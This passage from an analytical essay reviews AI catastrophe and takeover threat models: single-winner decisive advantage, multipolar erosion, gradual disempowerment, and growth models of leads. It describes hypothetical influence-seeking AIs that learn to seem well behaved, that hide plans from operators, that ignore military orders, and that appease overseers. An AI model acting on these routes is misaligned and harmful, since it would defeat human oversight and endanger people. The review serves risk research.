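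All 30,000 agents also work for one company, so they are evidence that there will be interactions to study inside a leading project, but not that there will be many independent projects.

### Patchwork AGI and the plural intelligence explosion

Drexler mostly describes systems that developers would assemble deliberately. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more concerned with systems that nobody planned. They suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone.

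Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to search for news and company filings. A third extracts revenue and income from the filings, a fourth writes and runs code to analyze the trends, and the coordinator combines the results. Together they can produce an analysis that none of them could produce alone. The researchers expect such groups to spread because the best model is too expensive for most jobs, so buyers will choose cheaper agents that are good enough. Shared technical standards already let agents from different makers find and use each other's skills. If connecting agents becomes cheap enough, the network could grow faster than the means of controlling it.

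General ability might then arrive without anyone noticing, because developers usually test one system at a time. It could build up gradually or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinating program. The paper proposes monitoring for tasks that a group of agents can solve but no member can solve alone, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. It also proposes separating markets of agents from the open internet and the real financial system. This scenario contradicts step 4, because a developer who checked only individual agents would miss that the group had become dangerous.

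The patchwork is a hypothesis, and the paper doesn't test it. The paper's evidence for one premise, that no single agent comes close to general ability, is also dated. It cites METR's measurements, in which most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put one model at 16 hours or more. The more a single agent can do, the less anyone needs a patchwork, although the argument from cost still applies to jobs that don't need the best model.

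In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of a single mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let people build on what others had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions handle more than any member understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing what those accounts did for the economy.

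Evans and colleagues also cite their own research on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate among several points of view, and that this debate accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. Developers had not trained the models to debate, but the models begin to do so when training rewards only correct answers. Evans and colleagues expect future agents to go further by splitting into copies that work on separate parts of a problem, then recombining the results. They want researchers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. For example, a government could use AI systems with different values to check one another, much as courts check ministries.

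This is good evidence that thinking can involve many perspectives, but weak evidence of who will be in control. The debate in a reasoning model takes place inside one network, which its owner can copy, retrain or switch off. The history also doesn't show that social intelligence prevents domination, since armies and empires are social too, and some have conquered their neighbors. The essay concludes that policies against a single superintelligent mind may target something that will never exist, but it leaves out the case of a single owner whose superintelligence consists of a million cooperating agents.

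### One owner with many services

Drexler accepts that AI could speed up AI research so much that a large gap opens between the first and second contenders, and that the leader's advantage in hacking, strategy or production could then be decisive. He adds that rapidly improving tools that a company keeps to itself could concentrate the strongest capabilities in one organization. In the example with ten tasks, a leader that has automated all ten develops new models 1.9 times as fast as a follower that has automated nine, although both rely entirely on services.

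Drexler does think people exaggerate what such a leader could do. Bostrom used "superpower" for an ability, such as hacking, in which one agent substantially exceeds the rest of civilization combined, so only one agent can have it at a time. Drexler contrasts this with a "supercapability", an ability that is merely enormous by today's standards. An AI that could break into any computer now in use would have a superpower if it appeared tomorrow. If other people had already used similar AI to repair their computers, the same skill might not let it break in. Drexler therefore describes a possible world in which AI systems have competed to design attacks and defenses, and strong defenses are in place before a dangerous agent exists. He leaves open who would bring this about.

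In such a world, the defenders would need services about as good as the attacker's and enough time to use them. An owner who kept the best services private could deny the defenders both. The owner could also rent out weaker services, let rivals come to depend on them, and withdraw them at a critical moment. Whether that would work depends on how many suppliers there are and how quickly customers can switch. Similarly, in the ring of ten companies, the damage depended on how many failed neighbors a company could survive.

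In the notation used earlier, the services view gives reasons to expect a higher B, because the race would involve markets, suppliers and shared tools as well as laboratories. It also gives reasons to expect a higher A, because a winner who ruled through millions of agents would still have to keep them working together and obeying orders. It doesn't determine p, the probability that somebody gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). A defender of the irrelevance argument can answer that the owner would train every agent to obey, and that obedient agents need no further study. But Drexler's main safeguard is to have services check one another, which does little good if the same owner can switch off the services doing the checking. The more completely one owner controls the services, the more it matters whether a fault in one can spread to the rest before anyone notices.

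## Replies from theory: catastrophes that need no single winner

The irrelevance argument assumes that an AI catastrophe starts when somebody wins. Several writers describe catastrophes in which nobody wins, or in which the winner appears only after people have lost most of their influence. In these accounts, people hand decisions to AI a few at a time because it does the work better or more cheaply, and anyone who refuses falls behind. The accounts differ on what drives the process and how it ends, so they contradict different steps of the argument.

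### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways AI catastrophe could happen, one slow and one sudden. He thinks failure will probably not match what he calls the stereotyped image, in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

The slow failure comes from how developers train AI. Machine learning improves a system by trial and error against a score, so it works best on goals that someone can measure quickly. An AI can learn to persuade voters by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. Trial and error can't teach it to help voters decide whether a candidate would make society better, because nobody can score the answer.

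Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Suppose victims in a city report 600 of its 1,000 crimes each year. With a month's work, a policing AI can either prevent 10 crimes, which removes 6 reports, or discourage 20 victims from reporting. After ten months, prevention would leave 900 crimes and 540 reports, while discouragement would leave all 1,000 crimes but only 400 reports. If developers reward the AI for reducing reports, it will learn to discourage victims.

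The city could notice this and start surveying residents instead. Christiano expects such corrections to work for a while. He thinks society eventually becomes too complicated for people to correct unaided, so they use AI for the corrections too, and that AI also pursues something easy to measure. Meanwhile, people may be getting richer, and they may never all agree that things have gone wrong. States that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily.

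The sudden failure involves AIs that seek influence. Training tries a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. An AI that sought influence would score well, because performing well is a way to gain more influence. Testing whether an AI seems well behaved may only train it to seem that way. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that training would do so by default.

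At first these AIs make themselves useful. A few fail badly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Over time, people come to depend on automation so heavily that they couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. The AIs then have more to gain from controlling what follows a collapse than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures can set off many more. It could also happen quietly, if military leaders gave an order and found that their automated forces ignored it.

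The slow failure contradicts step 1, because people lose the ability to steer society without any actor gaining a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). The sudden failure ends in something like a takeover, but it contradicts step 2. The AIs can take over only because many companies and governments spent years coming to depend on them.

### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) puts more of the blame on competition. His main example is the "production web". Someone publishes an algorithm that combines planning with language skills, and technology companies use it to build assistants for managers. The assistants turn out to handle almost all of a manager's job, including settling conflicts among staff. Companies that don't use them lose ground, so companies in nearly every industry adopt them.

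The most automated companies make deals fastest and begin to trade mainly with each other. Some supply materials, some build, and some use robots to manufacture almost anything. Together they can soon operate without any other company. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers with software and robots, and the workers leave with generous payments.

These companies sell people goods at very low prices, which makes it hard for anyone to prove in court that they are doing harm. They switch to their own digital currencies because banks are too slow, and governments can no longer trace their payments. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking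 water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

Competition can produce this trend even if no company changes how it is run. If half of an industry keeps people in charge and grows 5 percent a year, while the other half automates its management and grows 10 percent, the cautious half's share of output falls from 50 percent to 28 percent after 20 years and to 9 percent after 50.

Critch then retells the story with the roles changed, and it always ends the same way. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and the others must follow or lose importance. He calls the process behind these stories a robust agent-agnostic process because it tends to continue whichever actors carry out its steps. His everyday example is a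 group walking to a restaurant, where different people lead at different times and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the rest.

Critch adds that talking the whole group out of going to the restaurant can be easier than talking one person out of it. Similarly, shutting down one AI company, or giving one AI better goals, might be harder and less useful than reducing the competitive pressure on all of them. He wants people to work on individual companies and AIs as well as on the competitive pressure. This contradicts step 4, because someone who studied only the leading AI's goals would miss what kept the process going. Critch also thinks such processes can arise in both fast and slow takeoffs, so proving that takeoff will be fast wouldn't be enough to answer him.

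The AIs' goals matter more in Critch's story than his name for the process suggests. If each company's AI did what its shareholders wanted, the shareholders could presumably tell it not to use up the oxygen. They can't rely on this in the story, because training has given the AIs complicated goals that nobody understands, and even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. So the production web requires misaligned AI as well as competition. But even with obedient AI, a company that protected the air at its own expense would lose business to the others, so its shareholders would still need rules that every company had to follow.

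### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if every AI does as it is told. Economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy. These institutions have also always needed people to work and think for them, a less visible reason that Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more.

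In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of economic output, and about 60 percent of output has gone to labor for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work, money stops flowing mainly to workers. Early signs could be misleading, since wages in the paper's simplified model rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task.

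People might remain rich through investments or government payments while controlling less and less of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined its followers usually disappeared with them, which limited the harm it could do. AIs could spread an ideology without any human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early, mostly harmless example of a cultural pattern that AIs reproduce easily. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

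States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If a government collects 80 from workers and 20 from AI companies, a general strike would cost it 80 percent of its revenue. If the AI companies' payments grow to 720 and the workers still pay 80, the same strike would cost it 10 percent. The workers are no poorer, but the government has much less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can afford to ignore their citizens. The comparison has limits, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

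Even a healthy state can cause new trouble when it tries to repair a damaged economy. If the government taxes AI companies and pays people a basic income, people depend on the government just as it stops depending on them. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and then use the new laws to become richer. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore predicts that losses of influence in one area will spread to others.

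This account undermines the claim in step 3 that the outcome depends on the winner's goals, because the institutions around the AIs can drift away from what people want even if every AI has acceptable goals. But its evidence is plausible mechanisms and historical comparisons, and the paper doesn't estimate how fast institutions would drift or how likely people are to reverse it.

### Small harms and a breaking point

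Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls the two kinds of catastrophe decisive and accumulative. The decisive hypothesis is that a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a large total.

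Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other, to trace how such a collapse could develop. The collapse starts with a perturbation, such as a software bug in one AI model. The effects then propagate through a network, as when other systems rely on the faulty model or one trading error sets off automated responses across a market. A cascade follows, in which the damage grows as it spreads. One AI may build on another's mistake and make it worse, or the damage may return to where it started and begin another round. Finally, the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly.

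A small model shows how a threshold can move without anyone noticing. Suppose society's resilience can be at most 100. Every three months, ordinary disruptions reduce it by 10 points, and it recovers 12 percent of its current level. At 100 it recovers more than it loses, so it stays there. The breaking point is just above 83, where recovery only matches the loss. If a crisis removes 15 points, resilience falls to 85 and slowly climbs back. If a crisis removes 20 points, resilience falls to 80, where it recovers only 9.6 points a quarter and loses 10, so it declines to zero in about seven years.

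If misuse of AI raises routine losses from 10 points to 11.5, resilience still stays at 100, because society recovers 12 points a quarter. Someone who looked only at the level of resilience would see no change. But the breaking point rises to almost 96, so a crisis that removes 5 points is now enough to cause a collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the scenario, convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments of every kind watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that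 existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. People no longer trust what they hear, so governments struggle to restore order. Small errors in AI systems grow worse under the strain and disrupt hospitals and communications. Countries occupied with their own crises can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts become larger wars.

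Kasirzadeh's scenario is qualitative. She doesn't fit a model to data or estimate a probability, and she leaves computer simulations to future work. The order of events is plausible, but the scenario doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. She considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly around the world, but most of the world also recovered from it.

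Kasirzadeh's hypothesis contradicts step 1, because many AI systems cause the damage and none of them needs to gain a DSA. Her method is also relevant to step 4, because she applies it to the decisive hypothesis too. An AI with the goal of turning everything into paperclips must first gain control of computers, factories and energy grids, and how fast it succeeds depends on how these systems are connected.

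Other researchers have since adopted similar categories, though classifying a risk doesn't make it more likely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a non-linear risk that involves many agents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes systemic risks that don't require any single AI to behave badly.

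### Whether people would let it happen

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing people as bystanders. He says their scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would slow it. In his view, people who lose their work or their freedom to AI will organize against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers later broke threshing machines, and American screenwriters have gone on strike over AI. Jedlička expects other people to depend on AI for their living and to defend it, so the two sides may come into open conflict.

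He also expects the outcome to differ by region, because the United States, the European Union and China have different laws and institutions. Fear of a coming superintelligence could itself cause what he calls a "social singularity", an upheaval large enough to redirect AI development before anyone builds such a system.

Part of the criticism is overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk allows for local recoveries, and her scenario includes protests and riots. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that companies would use their wealth to win over governments and the public, and that a state with AI-run police could shut down unrest before it became a threat. The historical examples are also inconclusive, because Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

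Jedlička's stronger point is that neither paper works out what happens when a large part of the population fights back. Some countries might restrict AI while others don't, and a failed revolt might entrench the AI companies for decades. None of this supports the irrelevance argument. If he is right, a useful model of gradual catastrophe needs more kinds of actors than these papers include.

### If a takeover comes first

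People who expect a single winner can accept that AI would slowly erode human influence but object that a fast takeover would come before the erosion had finished. Christiano concedes much of this. The failures he describes require many people and companies to be using AI, which becomes less likely the faster progress is. If takeoff were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, with the same basic problems arising inside one AI laboratory.

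The strength of the objection depends on how quickly the erosion becomes irreversible and how soon a sudden takeover is likely, and nobody knows either. Suppose the erosion takes 20 years to become irreversible. If the chance of a sudden takeover is 5 percent each year, the erosion becomes irreversible before a takeover 36 percent of the time. If the chance is 20 percent each year, that figure falls to 1 percent.

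But a gradual loss of control could happen quickly. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by Critch, who saw a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. He put most of that chance between 2030 and 2040. On his timetable, the loss of control could be complete about as soon as many people expect an AI takeover.

In another version of the objection, the erosion ends in a takeover. Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post, thought its wording had misled readers, including a journalist at Vox, into imagining a future without robot armies. By the time people had lost control, Shulman wrote, AIs would command military force that humanity couldn't overcome even if it united. Wei Dai, another commenter, described a country that lets one AI run its whole economy in order to compete. That AI eventually gains a decisive advantage over everyone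 else and turns on them.

Christiano's later remarks also combine the two routes. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he described people building a collective system much more powerful than themselves. Eventually they can't undo the resulting changes, because by then almost everyone who does anything in the world is an AI that doesn't want them undone. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely scenarios involve a world in which very few people understand the most important domains.

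If erosion ends in this way, step 1 may be true while step 2 is false. Step 3 could fail too, because the "winner" might be a population of AIs that together control the world but don't share a set of goals.

### How erosion could help a would-be winner

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) depends on how strong the opposition is, so a smaller advantage should be enough if institutions decay. This is an inference from the definition of a DSA. The closest support comes from Christiano, who expects a catastrophe to become unrecoverable during a period of heightened vulnerability.

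In the resilience model above, an attacker at first had to do about 17 points of damage to cause a collapse, but only about 4 after misuse of AI became routine. An attacker whose ability to do damage doubles every year would therefore be able to cause a collapse about two years sooner. To take over the world, the attacker would also have to come out of the collapse stronger than everyone else. An AI that can run without human help might manage this more easily than a government whose own citizens were starving.

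Automation could also make a takeover harder, so whether it raises or lowers the advantage needed depends on where the threat comes from. A state with AI-run defenses may be better at stopping a foreign attack, but the same defenses would help anyone who gained control of them from inside. A dictator today needs people to enforce his orders, and Kulveit and colleagues note that soldiers and police can refuse or let others overthrow the government. With automated forces, a small group might need only the right passwords, and a misaligned AI might take control without them.

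The race for a DSA can in turn speed up the erosion. According to Kulveit and colleagues, states that rely on people for defense and economic planning may fall behind states that give more power to AI. So a government that fears losing the race has a reason to remove people from decisions sooner than it otherwise would.

If competition is what drives companies and states to replace people, a winner that suppressed competition could also stop the erosion. People would then depend on the winner's goodwill, which is close to what step 3 describes. This is the best case for the irrelevance argument, but it requires the winner to emerge while people can still influence its goals.

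Erosion that lowers the advantage needed for a DSA raises p, the probability that somebody gains one. The erosion comes from the behavior of many companies, governments and AIs, so anyone trying to lower p again would need to understand how these actors affect each other.

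## Growth models: when a small lead becomes a decisive one

Step 1 of the irrelevance argument is that some actor will gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Rivals can prevent this if they stay nearly as capable as the leader. Whether they can keep up depends on how fast AI improves and how much of the leader's progress reaches them. Researchers have built simple growth models of both.

### A slightly worse AI, slightly earlier

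In a 2018 essay, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because a worse version of almost anything is easier to make. He expected the worse version to have almost as large an effect on the economy and military power. The most powerful AI would then arrive in a world that similar systems had already transformed, and its owner's rivals would have AI nearly as good.

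Part of the argument against a sudden decisive lead is that investors and governments who think ahead would act before anyone could gain one. If a project could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train a less capable AI that still transformed the economy, and enjoyed six months of enormous profits. A rival could also have spent less, a little earlier, on a large military advantage and used it to seize what the project owned.

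Christiano thought most technologies had developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The best counterargument he knew came from evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no science or industry. He answered that evolution was never selecting for the ability to do science, while AI developers try to make every version as useful as they can, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly.

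Yudkowsky replied to the essay section by section in 2021. He accepted that every powerful AI will have predecessors, but denied that a predecessor with 95 percent of the technology must have anything like 95 percent of the impact. For example, nobody had a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that handled a tenth as many transactions. Some abilities are also worth little until they are complete. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of its plans from its operators has good reason to behave, because they would catch it, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything.

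He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny difference in the growth rate can decide whether the reaction dies out or grows. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about 7 after 5,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times as large, they multiply to about 148,000.

Yudkowsky also expected laws and bureaucracy to keep the earlier AIs from transforming the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if regulators need months to approve it. World output could therefore stay on trend until one AI was capable enough to ignore the regulators. He thought Christiano's point about rivals with slightly older weapons assumed that everyone could control the best AI they could build. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI that kills everyone has improved itself explosively and invented nanotechnology,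 and the AI of six months before had done nothing close to that.

Christiano answered that explosive self-improvement would have predecessors too. If one AI could become superintelligent in a day, another would have done it in a month some years earlier. He expected AI to overtake people at AI research when it was about as fast as they were. The field might then double its pace within a year, again in six months, and again in three. He conceded that takeoff would probably be sudden if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI in AI research for a long time and then started to.

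That hasn't happened. Christiano predicted that poor coding assistants would give way to slightly better ones and greatly speed up programming well before AI became able to end the world. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. This supports Christiano about the early stages, although 16 months is gradual only compared with the hours or days that Yudkowsky had in mind. It provides little evidence about the last stage, where their accounts differ most, which is why the two men had trouble finding anything to bet on.

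### What a three-month lead is worth

A rival that is only slightly behind in time may be far behind in capability. Suppose a follower improves along the same path as the leader but three months later. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is only 1.19 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every 4 months, the leader is 1.68 times as capable, and if it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable. The ratio is 2 raised to the number of doublings that fit into the lead, which is the lead divided by the doubling time.

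| Follower's delay | Capability doubles every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.19 | 1.68 | 8 |
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2 |
| A quarter of a month | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.19 |

If the growth rate rises over time, as in the earlier example based on Bostrom's equation, the ratio rises even though the delay stays the same. When the leader's capability follows K/(T − t), where K is a constant, t is the date in months and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity, a leader three months ahead is (T − t + 3)/(T − t) times as capable as the follower. Two years before T, the ratio is about 1.13. Three months before T it is 2, and half a month before T it is 7. Such a race could fit Christiano's view for years before fitting Yudkowsky's in the last few weeks.

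The lead needed to be decisive also depends on how many rivals there are and whether they unite. If we crudely assume that allies can add their capabilities together, a leader 1.68 times as capable as each of its rivals is weaker than any two of them combined, while a leader 8 times as capable would lose only to an alliance of nine or more.

The ratio can't be used to predict who would win a war, because nobody knows how research capability turns into power. One commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* argued that a DSA shouldn't require more than a majority of world output, because an AI that controlled that much could probably take over by ordinary military force. Even this is doubtful if rivals have nuclear weapons. On the other hand, an AI might be able to take over with a far smaller share through mass persuasion or hacking.

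### How sharing shrinks a lead

These calculations all assume that the follower stays equally far behind. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that it might, but later found a mistake in his argument.

In a post for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo considered Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He estimated at least a 30 percent chance that even such a soft takeoff would give a single AI project or AI the ability to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). People had told him this was impossible because one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

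He answered with a simple model. Projects discover ideas and choose whether to publish or hoard each one. A project can use all the public ideas plus those it has hoarded. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has hoarded 50 more, and each of ten rivals has hoarded 30. The leader can use 1,050 ideas and each rival only 1,030, even though the rivals have 300 secrets between them. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones, the gap grows.

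Kokotajlo inferred from military history that a lead of about 30 years would have been decisive since the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 years to 0.3 years should be enough. He thought a project could keep such a lead because spies and leakers would still be human and wouldn't work much faster than now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its best technology, because it could live on investors' money, as DeepMind did during its years without a profit.

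In his example, leaks, spying and sales cut a one-year lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, which implies a speedup of 30 to 300 times. At a speedup of 10 to 100 times, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years he thought necessary.

He later admitted a different mistake, which was confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project shares nothing, the leader's lead in ideas grows but its lead in time stays the same. He compared this to two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart.

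Most projects don't keep all their discoveries private. Kokotajlo considered a leader that makes 10 percent of its discoveries in-house and gets the other 90 percent from public sources. The public discoveries help its rival equally, so the leader's lead in time shrinks dramatically even though its lead in ideas grows slightly.

Suppose the leader is 300 ideas ahead and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so the follower is three years behind. Then suppose progress becomes ten times as fast for everyone. Public ideas add equally to both projects' stocks of ideas, while each project's in-house discoveries grow in proportion to its own stock.

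- If every discovery is in-house, the lead also grows tenfold, to 3,000 ideas. The follower now gains 1,000 a year and is still three years behind.
- If 10 percent are in-house, the lead grows only to about 380 ideas, and the follower needs less than five months to cover it.
- If 30 percent are in-house, the lead grows to about 600 ideas, or seven months.

Kokotajlo thought a three-year lead would be decisive if progress ran at ten times the old speed. A leader that makes 10 percent of discoveries in-house falls far short of that lead. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning one into a 30-year lead during the 20th century. When a commenter asked whether a decisive strategic advantage should depend on the lead in ideas instead of time, he agreed that this might make a better model. That model gives the same result, because the leader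 needs about 3,000 secret ideas and has about 380.

Kokotajlo withdrew only part of the argument. He still thinks that the lead needed for a DSA gets shorter as progress speeds up, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common today. He also thinks a company that does 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a DSA. In the example above, 30 percent isn't nearly enough, so his estimate requires a longer initial lead or better secrecy during the takeoff. He does expect leaks and spying to speed up less than the technology. But he was comfortable predicting only that a DSA is "probably" more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change, and he gave no new figure to replace the 30 percent.

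Kokotajlo also discovered that he and Christiano disagreed less than he had thought. Christiano found it plausible that a major power could pull ahead of the others and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo was imagining a company that gains control of the United States government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, not through war, and probably after its own AIs have gained control of the company. A DSA gained that way would depend on courts, voters and officials as well as on the technology.

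### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Whether three months is a long time depends on how fast AI will be improving by then. According to *davidson on takeoff speeds*, an earlier model by Tom Davidson predicted about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. More recent models focus on software, because a company can use a better AI for research almost immediately, while better chips take years to build.

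Chan's coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Davidson. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Whether software improvements alone could cause one depends largely on the returns to research effort, a number they call r. Better software gives a company a larger AI workforce, but the remaining discoveries also get harder to make. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the growing workforce more than offsets the added difficulty, and gradually fades if r is below 1.

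Ho and Whitfill, whose analysis Chan and colleagues use, found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, within about a year and a half AI would be progressing ten times as fast as it is today.

How much a lead matters depends heavily on where r falls between 1.2 and 1.9. Suppose two projects automate all their research three months apart, the first doubling of efficiency takes four months, and doubling the AI workforce doubles the speed of research. One year after the leader automates its research, it is almost 6 times as capable as the follower if r is 1.9, but only twice as capable if r is 1.2. If r is 0.8, the ratio is about 1.5 and falling.

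Full automation is still some way off. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI already helps enough with research to make progress accelerate without more people or computing power. They measure each link in the process by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1 percent. In their basic model, algorithmic progress accelerates by itself when

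a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, b is the effect of AI capability on that discovery, and c is the effect of better algorithms on capability. Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.7 and c is 0.8. The total, a + bc, is 0.86, and any acceleration dies out. If AI becomes more helpful and b rises to 1, the total is 1.1 and the acceleration sustains itself. Because b and c multiply, a low value of either can stop the acceleration even if the other is high.

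Cunningham and colleagues apply this to real companies using an index of AI capability made by the research group Epoch AI. They calculate that for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive, which multiplies productivity by about 4 over ten points. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9 percent per point, or about 2.4 times over ten points. They think the effect of each point has been growing lately, so AI could cross the threshold soon.

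This is consistent with an r above 1, because the estimates of r describe what would happen after AI had taken over all the research, while the 9 percent comes from companies where people still do some of it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2025 study by Eth and Davidson also found that the direct effect, a, has been too small to sustain acceleration without help from more capable AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes two kinds of improvement. AI can become capable of more research tasks, or it can use less computing power for the tasks it already does. In his model, a software explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. Capability has probably been improving fast enough, but efficiency is borderline. A software explosion occurs in 49 percent of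 his simulations. The figure reflects how uncertain the inputs are, especially efficiency, and would change with better data from AI companies.

Chan and colleagues also note that training a leading model can take three months or more, so doubling capability every month would be hard unless developers can keep improving a model they have already trained. Experiments need computing power too, and the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they must.

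Acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose training has two parts that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that part's cost by a factor of 10 makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and cutting it by a factor of 100 raises this only to 1.98. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. A leader might look unbeatable during a growth spurt, but its followers could catch up after the spurt stalled. The leader would have to turn its lead into control of something lasting before they did.

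Faster AI research also doesn't necessarily bring power over anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones didn't. A project with superb AI researchers might still need factories, soldiers or political support to take over the world.

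### What rivals, customers and thieves contribute

These estimates concern how fast AI might improve. They don't estimate the size of the lead, which depends on what other people do. If capability doubles every month, a follower three months behind faces a leader 8 times as capable. If the follower steals a model that the leader finished a week ago, the ratio drops to about 1.2. Chan and colleagues say that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare. They add that the spread of technology could help keep any one actor from dominating.

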